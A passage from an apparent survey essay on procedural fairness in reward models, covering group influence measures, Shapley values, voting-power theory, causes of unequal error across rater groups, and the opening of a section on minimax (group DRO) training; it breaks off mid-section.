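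These results show that influence estimates can be useful for large reward models. They do not show that the magnitudes of the estimates are accurate, because computing the exact values for comparison is infeasible. Min and colleagues also studied individual labels, not social groups. One could add up the scores of a group's members, but the total would still tend to underestimate the influence of large groups.

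The choice of validation set matters even more. When Min and colleagues took it from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. If the validation comparisons all come from the majority, a minority's sincere choices may raise the validation loss and look like errors. A developer who deletes or flips those labels to clean the data would unknowingly reduce the minority's influence.

### Shapley values

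Removing one group at a time can undervalue groups with similar data, since the model can learn from one what it would have learned from the other. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by considering every order in which the groups could join the training data. A group's value is the average change in a score V when it joins. For K groups, the value of group g is

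φ_g = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] · [V(S with g) − V(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of other groups. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied this idea to training data. They show that, up to a constant factor, it is the only method that satisfies three conditions:

- Data that never changes the score gets a value of zero.
- Two sources that always contribute equally get the same value.
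- If the score is a sum of several scores, the value is the sum of the values for each.

The exact calculation requires training a model on every combination of groups, which means 1,024 models for ten groups. Ghorbani and Zou therefore add data in randomly sampled orders and stop once the score barely changes.

The usual score is accuracy, so the Shapley value measures how much a group improves the model's performance, not how much it changes the model. Suppose the untrained setting is 1/2 and V is minus the average error across the three groups in the first table. The group that wants 1 then has a value of −0.074, because it often moves the setting away from what most people want, while the others have 0.051 each, even though all three have the same influence. When Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres as data sources for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a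 negative value, possibly because its patients differed from the general population.

Shapley values for groups also depend on how one draws the groups. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting a group raises its total value when returns to data diminish in a certain way. Suppose performance is the square root of the amount of data, and group A has one unit and group B has two. Their values are 0.66 and 1.07. If B splits into two groups of one unit each, the combined value of those two groups is 1.15, and A's value falls to 0.58, although the data hasn't changed.

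Lee and colleagues calculate a value for each data point and add up the values within each group. They prove that no other method keeps a group's value independent of how the others divide themselves while meeting the usual Shapley conditions. But this doesn't stop people from submitting copies or paraphrases of their own data. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proposes grouping such near-copies before valuing them.

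### Do weights still matter in flexible networks?

In the regression, weights matter because one slope can't fit both groups. A large neural network can often fit every training example, and then there may be no trade-off between the groups for the weights to affect. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to classify cats and dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), networks trained with very different weights classified about the same share of images as dogs.

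In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) use a linear classifier to explain why giving some examples more weight can leave a model's boundary unchanged. Once the classifier gets every example right, it can keep lowering the usual loss by making its scores more extreme. Its boundary then approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Giving an example three times the weight is like including three copies of it, and copies don't change where the nearest examples are. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a more general theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

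A similar result holds for squared error. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a linear model fits every point and the inputs are linearly independent, its final parameters depend on its starting parameters and the data, but not on the weights given to the examples. The paper extends this result to very wide networks and to methods that change the weights during training, including a common method of minimax training. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

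Later work suggests several ways to make weights count:

- *A different loss.* Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to how fast the usual loss shrinks as predictions become more confident. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, weighting improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss. In their linear analysis, the weight that balanced the errors was the cube of the imbalance, or about 1,000 for data with a ratio of 10 to 1.
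- *Stopping early.* Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on images of digits, with 100 examples of each common digit and 10 of each rare one. Without weighting, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weighting, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both versions eventually reach the same point.
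- *Changing the data.* Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class did change the predictions, even though weighting the loss by the same ratio did not.

Most of this evidence comes from image classification, so applying it to reward models takes some care. If two groups label the same pair and choose opposite responses, a model with no information about who is asking can't fit both labels, so the weights continue to matter. But if each pair has a single label, a flexible model could memorise all the labels despite the disagreement. Byrd and Lipton tested something similar by flipping 5% of the labels, and the weights still had little effect once the network had fitted all the labels.

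Ordinary training of language models may stop well before this point. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, but developers typically trained it for only three or four. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* reports that its method, which gives high-loss groups more weight, improved results for the worst-served groups and reduced the imbalance in losses across groups. Weights can work in preference training, but the influence they give a group also depends on how long the developer trains and whether different groups label the same pairs.

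## When do equal influence and equal error go together?

When a vote is yes-or-no and every combination of votes is equally likely, voting theory gives an exact formula linking a voter's chance of changing the result to their chance of getting the result they voted for, so voters with equal influence are equally successful. The formula can fail when some combinations are more likely than others, and people with equal votes can then have very different chances of getting the result they want.

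### Success, decisiveness and luck

A voting rule specifies which sets of yes-voters are enough to pass a proposal. A voter's *success* is the probability that the result matches their vote, and their *decisiveness* is the probability that changing their vote would change the result. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, point out that calculating either one requires both the voting rule and the probability of each pattern of votes.

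A decisive voter is always successful, because an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal. But a voter can also succeed without being decisive, for instance as one of many on the winning side. The political philosopher Brian Barry called this part of success *luck* in 1980, which gives the equation

success = decisiveness + luck

Suppose three people decide by majority, and each independently votes yes or no with equal probability. A voter is decisive when the other two split, which happens half the time. When the other two agree, the voter sides with them in half of those cases. The voter therefore wins without being decisive 1/4 of the time (luck) and wins 3/4 of the time overall (success).

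Barry divided success slightly differently. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is the increase in that probability that comes from trying. A person who stays out of the three-person vote gets the result they want half the time, so on Barry's definition luck is 1/2 and decisiveness is 1/4. The total is still 3/4. Later authors mostly use the first definition, as does the rest of this section.

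### The formula and its limits

To derive the formula, fix everyone else's votes and compare what happens when one voter says yes and when that voter says no. If the voter is decisive, they succeed either way. If not, the result is the same either way, so they succeed in exactly one of the two cases. When all patterns are equally likely, a voter with decisiveness D therefore has success

S = D + (1 − D)/2

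2S = 1 + D

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace this relation to a 1946 paper by the British geneticist Lionel Penrose, which most voting theorists overlooked for decades. Researchers usually credit it to Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*. When all patterns are equally likely, decisiveness is called the Penrose-Banzhaf index and success is called the Rae index.

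The Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community in 1958 is a real example. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed 12 of the 17. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, count the 64 possible voting patterns. France is successful in 42 of them, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32, so the formula gives decisiveness of 5/16, 3/16 and 0. Luxembourg would have got its way half the time even though its vote could never matter. Every other country had an even number of votes, so their combined votes for a proposal could never be exactly one short of 12.

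The formula also shows that two rules can each give everyone equal decisiveness and equal success, but at different levels. Under majority rule, each of the three people in the earlier example has decisiveness of 1/2 and success of 3/4. If passing a proposal required unanimity, these would fall to 1/4 and 5/8 for everyone.

*Success versus decisiveness* (Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano, 2004) proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. The proof starts with two rules. Let a be the probability that everyone votes yes, b the probability that everyone except voter i does, and q the probability that voter i votes no.

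- If a proposal needs everyone's vote, voter i has success a + q and decisiveness a + b. The formula then requires 2a + 2q = 1 + a + b.
- If a proposal needs everyone's vote except voter i's, voter i has success a + q − b and decisiveness 0. The formula then requires 2a + 2q − 2b = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = b. Similar rules for smaller and smaller sets of yes-voters show that changing one person's vote never changes the probability of a pattern, so every pattern is equally likely. For one voter under one particular rule, the formula holds under a much weaker condition, whenever the voter is on the winning side in half of the votes they cannot change.

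### Do the two measures at least rank voters alike?

Developers may only want to know which groups have more influence and which have more success. Freixas and Pons, in *Similarities and differences between Success and Decisiveness*, study this weaker question for people who vote independently. With three or more voters, the two rankings are the same under every rule exactly when all voters have the same probability of voting yes, which doesn't have to be one half. Under the same condition, the ranking by luck is reversed.

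If the probabilities differ, the rankings can conflict even for two voters with identical roles. Under a rule from their proof, a proposal needs Carol's vote and the vote of either Ann or Bob. Suppose Ann votes yes 20% of the time, Bob 60% and Carol 25%. Ann is decisive when Carol votes yes and Bob votes no, which is 10% of the time, and Bob is decisive 20% of the time. But Ann is successful 73% of the time and Bob only 53%, because few proposals pass and Ann opposes most of them.

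### What changes when votes are related

The next table has the same three voters but changes how their votes are related, and the last row also changes the rule. Each cell lists the values for voters 1, 2 and 3 in order.

| Rule and votes | Success | Decisiveness | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, independent even votes | 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Majority, 1 and 2 always agree, 3 is independent | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
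| Voter 1 decides alone, everyone agrees | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

When voters 1 and 2 always agree, they always win. Voter 3 can never change the result and wins only when they agree with the other two. Majority rule still counts all three votes equally, so the inequality comes entirely from the pattern of preferences. The formula 2S = 1 + D fails for voters 1 and 2, for whom 2S is 2 and 1 + D is 3/2, but holds for voter 3.

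If voter 1 is a dictator and the others happen to want the same things, everyone always gets the outcome they want, even though only voter 1 has any influence. The voters would discover this inequality only when their preferences diverged, so equal success can't show that a procedure gives people an equal say.

Luck is equal for all three voters under majority rule, because a voter who wins without being decisive must be part of a unanimous vote, which includes all three. Gaps in success therefore always equal gaps in decisiveness, however the votes are related.

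That link no longer holds with five voters. Suppose four of them always agree and the fifth always votes the other way. Every vote ends four to one, so no single voter is ever decisive. All five therefore have zero individual influence, yet the fifth always loses. The four have a lot of influence as a group, which is one reason to measure influence for groups as well as individuals when looking for a persistent minority.

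Related votes need not create inequality. If the rule and the probabilities both treat all voters alike, everyone has the same success and the same decisiveness, even where the formula fails. Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, compares two such cases for large majority votes. In one, people vote independently and evenly. In the other, they share a common probability of voting yes, which is itself equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 101 voters, his formulas give:

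| Votes | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and even | 8% | 54% |
| Shared inclination | 1% | 75% |

As the number of voters grows, success approaches 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second, while decisiveness approaches zero in both. A shared inclination therefore makes voters more likely to get the outcome they want, even though a single vote almost never changes it.

The second case is closer to real voting bodies. *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters, and Voting Power* (Klößner and Schmidtchen, 2013) cites evidence that votes are positively correlated among judges on the US Supreme Court and among states in the EU Council. In the paper's model, more correlation typically raises success and luck and lowers decisiveness. When votes are positively correlated, even a voter with no power succeeds more than half the time.

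### Influence under the rule and influence in practice

Whether voter 3 has equal influence when the other two always agree depends on the kind of influence. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish *a priori* voting power, which comes from the rule alone, from actual voting power, which also depends on preferences, persuasion and political weight. They calculate a priori power by treating all voting patterns as equally likely. This gives voter 3 a decisiveness of 1/2, the same as everyone else, but given the actual preferences it is 0.

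Felsenthal and Machover compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, which isn't meant to make people equally successful. Equal a priori power seems the better standard for judging a procedure, since a rule that equalised actual decisiveness would have to change whenever opinions did. But we can't infer much from it about what will happen to voter 3, because a priori power may be of little help in predicting a particular vote (Napel 2017, *Voting Power*).

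The formula can therefore mislead about the people who use the rule, even when it is true of the rule itself. If a developer showed that all groups had equal a priori influence and then used 2S = 1 + D to conclude that they would be equally well served, the developer would be assuming that the groups' preferences are unrelated.

Lukes and Haglund object to calling the rest of success luck. They are criticising the political scientist Keith Dowding, who described capitalists as "systematically lucky" because society's structure often gives them what they want without their doing anything. Lukes and Haglund argue that chance can't be the whole explanation when some people's interests match outcomes year after year, and that the word "luck" draws attention away from the political choices that produced the match. Powerful people can also shape what others believe to be in their own interest.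 Decisiveness doesn't capture this because it measures only influence through the vote. If voter 2 always agrees with voter 1 because voter 1 controls the news that voter 2 reads, the two have equal decisiveness, but voter 1 has more power.

### From votes to reward models

Under some strong assumptions, a reward model's rankings follow a majority vote exactly. Suppose three equally weighted groups label the same pairs of responses, the members of each group agree with each other, and the model can fit every pair separately. The predicted probability for a response is then the share of groups that chose it, as in the earlier example with one setting, so the model gives the higher rank to the response that at least two groups prefer.

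A group's accuracy is then its success. Its decisiveness is the share of pairs whose ranking would flip if the group changed its choice. If all patterns of choices are equally likely, the formula becomes

error = (1 − decisiveness)/2

and groups have equal error exactly when they have equal influence.

The order of the two responses in a pair is arbitrary, so developers can shuffle it until each group picks the first response about half the time. But they can't make the groups' choices unrelated to each other. With three groups, that would require any two of them to agree on only half of the pairs, which is unlikely when one response is correct and the other is nonsense.

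In a more plausible case, all three groups agree on 60 of 100 pairs, group 3 disagrees with the other two on 30, and groups 1 and 2 each disagree with the other two on 5. The model's accuracy is 95% for groups 1 and 2 and 70% for group 3. Groups 1 and 2 are each decisive on 35 pairs, and group 3 is decisive on 10. Both error and decisiveness are therefore unequal, even though the groups have equal weights.

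#### Graded outputs

A vote has only two possible results, but a reward model's scores can change without changing which response ranks higher. When groups 1 and 2 always agree, group 3 never changes the ranking, but when it disagrees with them, it raises the predicted probability of its preferred response from 0 to 1/3. If influence means how much a group changes the model, group 3 has as much influence as either of the other groups.

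Weights affect influence differently in voting than in averaging. Napel describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them form a majority, so all three have the same a priori power. If a model instead averages three groups' targets with these weights, the first group has more than three times the influence of the third.

The same difference appears when groups vary in size. Suppose each group settles its position by majority and then votes as a bloc. Napel explains that if members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, a member's chance of being decisive within the group is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. A group four times as large as another therefore needs only twice the power for members of both groups to have equal influence. In a weighted average, each member's influence is the group's weight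 divided by its size, so a group four times as large needs four times the weight.

Averaging has its own version of the formula. Suppose each group's target is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, the targets are unrelated, and the model's setting is their weighted average. The expected squared error for group i is

E_i = 1 + (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²) − 2w_i

Only the last term differs between groups, so equal influence again means equal expected error. With three equally weighted groups, each has an expected error of 0.67. But if groups 1 and 2 always share a target, the errors become 0.22, 0.22 and 0.89, even though each group still has a third of the influence. Averaging therefore differs from the three-person majority vote, where gaps in success always match gaps in actual decisiveness.

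How developers use the scores determines which picture fits better. If they only pick the higher-ranked response, group 3 changes the probability but not the response users see, and the model behaves like a vote. An optimiser with a weak drift penalty comes close to this, as in the earlier example where a group with a third of the influence saw its preferred response about once in a thousand tries.

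Klößner and Schmidtchen partly extend Barry's equation to graded outcomes. They measure success, luck and decisiveness as distances between what voters want and what they get, and the equation still holds. But their voters choose between a proposal and the status quo, so the result doesn't cover a model whose output can fall anywhere between the two.

#### Many questions at once

The example with 100 pairs treats each pair as a separate vote. Real reward models use the same parameters for every pair, so a label on one pair can change how the model ranks another. A group's labels might lose on every pair of medical answers and still affect how the model scores jokes, by training it to prefer shorter responses. To measure this influence, a developer has to change many of the group's labels together, because flipping one at a time would miss most of it.

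#### New comparisons

In an election, success is measured on the same votes that produced the result, whereas a reward model is tested on new comparisons, often from people who supplied none of the training data. A group that labelled nothing has no influence over the model, but the model may still predict the group's choices well if its preferences resemble those of groups that did label, in which case all of the group's success is luck, in Barry's terms.

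Full influence doesn't guarantee low error either. In a vote, a dictator always gets the outcome they vote for, but a model trained only on one group's labels still can't have an error on that group below the group's noise floor.

Labels can also differ from preferences. *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction* (van den Brink and Steffen, 2012) uses "success" for a result that matches a person's vote and "satisfaction" for one that matches what the person wanted. The two coincide in the standard model, where everyone votes at once and has no reason to vote insincerely. People who label responses may be tired or misread an answer, so a model can predict a group's labels accurately without accurately predicting its members' preferences.

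## Why do groups with equal influence get unequal errors?

A model can give every group equal influence and still predict some groups' preferences worse than others', for four main reasons. A group may want something far from the compromise the model learns, its members' choices may be hard to predict, it may have supplied too few labels, or the model's features may suit other groups better. Developers need to know which cause applies, because a remedy for one may not help with another.

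### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. The group's average error is then

error = noise + bias + variance

- Noise is the error of the best possible predictor, which is the group's noise floor.
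- Bias is the loss of the models' average prediction relative to the best predictor.
- Variance is how far the individual models' predictions scatter around their average.

Squared error is the sum of the three parts. For the share of wrong predictions, a majority vote among the models replaces the average, and variance is subtracted wherever the majority is wrong, because some models then get the right answer by disagreeing with the majority. The noise term is also multiplied by a factor that depends on how often the models agree with the best predictor.

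The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. These differences can cancel out, so two groups can have equal error even if one has very noisy labels and the model fits the other badly.

| Cause of a gap | Part of the error | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the compromise | Bias | More weight for the group, or a model that knows who is asking |
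| Unpredictable choices | Noise | More information about the prompt or the user |
| Too few labels | Variance | More labels from the group |
| Features that suit other groups better | Bias or noise | A model or inputs that capture what the group cares about |

### Distance from the compromise

In the earlier example with one setting, all of the error is bias. The setting is 1/3 no matter how much data the developers collect, and the group that wants 1 has an error of 4/9 because 1/3 is far from 1.

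Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a similar result for reward models. The distance between the pooled model's parameters and the ones that would suit a group best is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's weight, D limits the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. More precisely, ε is how much further the group's preferences are from some comparison group's than any other group's are. Raising a group's weight from 10% to 50% lowers this minimum by less than half. In their experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, most people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored the wish for brevity.

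Conflict between groups can reduce a shared model's average accuracy to about chance. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 users in four groups of ten. Each group preferred a different combination of elementary or PhD-level answers and humorous or serious ones. One shared reward model had an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 92.2% for separate models trained on each group. The shared model's accuracy ranged from about 20% for the group that wanted elementary, serious answers to about 80% for the group that wanted PhD-level, humorous ones.

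Distance explains the low average but not the range. Users are split evenly on every pair of responses, so any shared ranking is right half the time, and the best shared model would give both responses the same score. But the scores differed by about 2.4 points on average, which corresponds to a predicted probability of about 92% that a user prefers the higher-scored response. An even split can't have tipped the model towards one group, so chance during training is a likely explanation.

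Fitting a separate classifier to each group doesn't always reduce error. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that it raised both groups' error rates, because neither classifier could learn from the other group's data. Separate classifiers help when the groups' disagreement reduces accuracy more than the lost data does.

How distinctive a group is also depends on how one defines it. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) measured the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders, using safety ratings of AI-generated images. The ratio was only 1.03 for Generation Z raters, but 1.38 for Black Generation Z raters. A broad group with an ordinary error rate could therefore contain a smaller group that the compromise suits badly. The ratio can't serve as an estimate of noise, though, because it rises both when members agree more with each other and when they agree less with outsiders.

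### Unequal noise floors

Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different noise floors, a model can have the same expected error for both only if it gets more information or does worse than the best predictor. The best predictor has no bias or variance, so the gap between its errors for the two groups is the difference in their noise. To close that gap without new information, a developer has to add bias or variance to the predictions for the group with less noise.

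They argue that this trade makes sense only if the model is already close to the best predictor and the developer can't measure anything else that would help. Both conditions are hard to check. In income data on 32,561 people, one method estimated the noise floor at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another estimated it at 0.1% to 4.0% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women, so the two methods' ranges don't overlap for either group. However, a developer comparing two models on the same data doesn't need to know the noise, because it is the same for both.

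*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) proposes equalising only the errors that come from the limits of the model, and ignoring those that come from inherent uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) makes a related distinction, and finds that when the distribution of the data is known, the best existing fairness methods remove almost all of the unfairness that better methods could remove. Ignoring errors from noisy labels is less reasonable when the developer causes the noise. If one group gets confusing instructions or too little time, its labels become less predictable for reasons unrelated to its preferences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that under the Bradley-Terry model, a strong preference expressed inattentively is indistinguishable from a weak one.

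Noise can also make a model look fair when it isn't. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if labelling errors are more common in one group, a classifier that satisfies a fairness test on the recorded labels will fail it on the true ones. Suppose a reward model matches 80% of each group's labels. The first group labels perfectly, but 10% of the second group's labels are accidental errors, unrelated to the model's mistakes. The model then matches 80% of the first group's real preferences and 87.5% of the second's.

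The number of raters per item also affects measured gaps, as Bisharat and colleagues warned. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this by keeping one random rating per group for each item and recalculating how well language models matched each group. For base models, which had no training to follow instructions, the gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. For instruction-tuned models, the gaps between racial groups shrank but remained in every model.

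### Too few labels

A shortage of labels can raise every group's error equally, leaving the gap between groups unchanged. For example, if chance differences in the training data make the single setting vary around 1/3 with a variance of 0.01, every group's expected error rises by 0.01. A shortage hurts one group more than others only if the model has to learn something that mainly concerns that group, such as how to judge answers to questions that only its members ask.

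Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, capture this in a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as data grows:

error of group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

- The first term depends on n_g, the number of examples from the group, and covers what only the group's own data can teach.
- The second depends on n, the total number of examples, and covers what anyone's data can teach.
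- The third, δ_g, is the error that remains with unlimited data, which consists of noise and any remaining bias.

The constants σ and τ set the size of the first two terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink. If each group has its own model, τ is zero because other groups' data doesn't help. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction, σ is zero. Most cases are in between. For instance, two groups might respond to every feature in the same way, except that one gives higher ratings overall. Everyone's data then helps to estimate the shared response to the features, but only a group's own data helps to estimate its overall rating level.

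The formula also gives the mix of data that minimizes average error across the population. A group's share of the data should be proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is its share of the population. If p is 1 and σ is the same for both groups, a minority of 10% should supply 25% of the data. Even a developer who wants only to minimize average error should therefore collect more labels per person from the minority.

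The law has an important limitation for preference data because it treats δ_g as fixed and assumes that extra data from other groups never hurts. When groups disagree, each group's labels pull the shared model away from what the others want, so the bias depends on the mix of groups in the data. Extra data also hurt in one of Rolf and colleagues' own datasets, which contains skin images from several studies. A model trained without the largest study ranked malignant above benign lesions slightly better in the other studies, with an AUC of 0.905 instead of 0.890.

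#### Reweighting or collecting more

A developer can give a small group more influence by raising the weight of its labels, but this also magnifies the random errors in those labels. Suppose group A supplies 990 labels and group B supplies 10, and each group gets half of the total weight. If each label's random error has variance s², B's labels add 0.25s²/10 = 0.025s² to the variance of the setting. If B supplied 500 labels with the same total weight, they would add 0.0005s², a fiftieth as much.

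Rolf and colleagues compared weighting with better data collection on five datasets, keeping the amount of training data fixed and varying each group's share. Weighting helped most when one group was nearly absent, and less when the mix was already good. It had little effect on predictions of income and online course completion, and it increased the error on book ratings. On the two image datasets, training to minimise the highest group loss reduced group errors more than weighting did. But starting with a good mix of data helped more consistently than any of these methods.

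They also tried choosing the mix from a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres. They fitted the scaling law to the pilot and picked the mix with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. On average, this gave the worse-off genre a lower error than equal shares or population shares did. But the recommended share for one genre in a new sample of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten trials, so a developer couldn't safely rely on a single pilot.

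#### When shares of the data don't matter

Adding labelled data from a badly served group sometimes doesn't improve a model's performance on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was just as accurate for older patients when its fine-tuning data included none of them. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor poor initial performance on it reliably predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share.

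How differently the original model represented the two groups did help to predict it. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for fine-tuning that changes only a model's last layer. If the model represents two groups' examples with the same label nearly alike, the groups' shares have little specific effect on either group's accuracy. Two groups that compare the same responses but make opposite choices don't meet this condition, since the pairs in which one group prefers the first response are the pairs in which the other prefers the second, so their shares can still matter a great deal.

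Equal shares are also rarely the only good mix. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to calculate the average accuracy across four groups for 117,649 mixes. Equal shares gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes, including some very unequal ones, gave at least 91.8%.

#### Chance differences between models

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue that many published gaps between groups depend on which model the researchers happened to train. For each of several standard datasets, they trained 101 models on resampled versions of the data. On COMPAS, a dataset about which defendants reoffend, the models split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of people, so a single model's prediction for them was close to a coin flip. When they combined the models and withheld predictions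 where the models disagreed too much, nearly all the gaps became very small.

On COMPAS, the average gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was only 2.1 percentage points before the hardest predictions were withheld. Withholding them might hide some unfairness, but the gap was already small. These were simple classifiers, not reward models, but with either kind, a developer who finds a gap in one model should train several more before looking for a cause.

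### Dividing 1,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 labels from two groups of equal size. With n labels from the group in question, the error is 10/n for group A and 40/n for group B, perhaps because B's members ask about more varied subjects. These formulas use only the first term of the scaling law, with p = 1. The last two columns add noise floors of 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B.

| Labels from A / B | A's error | B's error | A's error with noise | B's error with noise |
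|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.280 |
| 333 / 667 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.260 |
| 200 / 800 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 70 / 930 | 0.143 | 0.043 | 0.243 | 0.243 |

Without noise, an even split gives B four times A's error, and a 200/800 split makes the errors equal. The average error is 0.05 in both cases, so moving from equal shares to equal error doesn't raise it. A 333/667 split has the lowest average error, 0.045, but gives the groups neither equal shares nor equal error.

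With noise, equal error requires about 70 labels from A and 930 from B. Compared with the even split, A's error rises by 0.123 and B's falls by only 0.037. The trade-off is worst in the last step, where cutting A's labels from 200 to 70 raises A's error by 0.093 and lowers B's by 0.007, which is close to levelling down.

A bigger budget would not solve this. B's error can never fall below 0.20, so A's error must stay above 0.20 to match, and the developer can use fewer than 100 of A's labels even with a million available. Error can also fall much more slowly with real data than in this example. For older patients in the skin image dataset, Rolf and colleagues estimated p at 0.20, which means that halving the first term takes 32 times as many images.

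### Features that suit one group better

Suppose one group prefers short answers and another prefers medical advice that fits the drugs sold in its country. A reward model can easily learn the first preference. If it can't detect which drugs are available where, its predictions for the second group will stay near 50%. This error is noise if the model's inputs lack the necessary information, and bias if the information is there but the model can't use it. Weighting the groups equally wouldn't give the second group equal influence either, because labels hardly change the model's scores if they don't follow any feature it can detect.

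The dialect experiment by Mire and colleagues comes close to isolating this cause. They translated the texts from mainstream English into African American Language and kept the same preference labels, and accuracy fell. For one prompt, a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model scored a refusal higher in the mainstream version but scored a response that gave out the PIN higher in the translated version.

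All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream responses than to their automatic translations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, only six of the models scored the mainstream version higher on average.

Chen and colleagues suggest finding the situations where a gap is largest and collecting more information about them. In their income data, the model wrongly predicted a low income for 41% of high-earning women in managerial jobs, compared with 16% of the men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% for women and 46% for men. The gap among managers may be larger because the available data explained men's pay better than women's, in which case more detailed job categories might narrow it.

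### A simulation with three equal groups

These causes are easy to confuse, as a simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues shows. In it, one pooled reward model was more accurate for some groups of artificial raters than for others, although the three groups were equal. Their proposed method sorts the comparisons into three clusters and trains a separate reward model on each. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 68.8% for the first group, from 56.2% to 63.5% for the second, and from 40.3% to 73.1% for the third. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

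The paper attributes the original gap to a majority dominating the training. But each of the 60 raters judged 15 to 18 prompts, so no group can have supplied more than about 38% of the comparisons. "Majority" might refer to cluster size, but the paper doesn't explain the term or report the sizes.

Each group's distance from the compromise is a better candidate. Concise answers had 20 to 35 words, technical ones 40 to 60, and detailed ones 60 to 90, so a compromise on length would suit the technical group best. The paper doesn't match its accuracy figures to the three tastes, so this is a guess. Noise may also contribute. The paper describes the setting as noise-free, but it set the raters' consistency within each group at 85%, 85% and 80%.

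Averaging preferences also can't fully explain the pooled model's overall accuracy of 46.9%, because a model that followed the majority's choice on every pair would be right at least half the time. The shortfall could be chance, since the test set had only about 15 raters and 240 comparisons. The narrowing of the gap between groups could also be chance, since with about 80 comparisons per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is roughly 8 points. The 21-point rise in overall accuracy is much harder to attribute to chance.

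Gopinadh and colleagues assess procedural fairness only by accuracy, so their results don't show that the groups had unequal influence over the pooled model. Separate models can improve predictions just by removing the need to compromise between the groups.

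## What does training for the worst-served group do to everyone's influence?

Minimax training minimises the error of the worst-served group. The training process, rather than the developers, sets the groups' weights, raising the weight of any group with a high error. Groups that the model serves better lose weight, and some can lose all their influence.

### From the highest error to a set of weights

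Minimax training looks for the model with the lowest value of

max over groups of L_g = max over weights of (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K)

where L_g is group g's average loss and the weights add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when the worst-served group has all the weight. The right side is the usual weighted objective, except that the weights now change to make the loss as high as possible.

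Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used this form to train neural networks. The approach is known as group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. In outline, each round of their algorithm has two steps:

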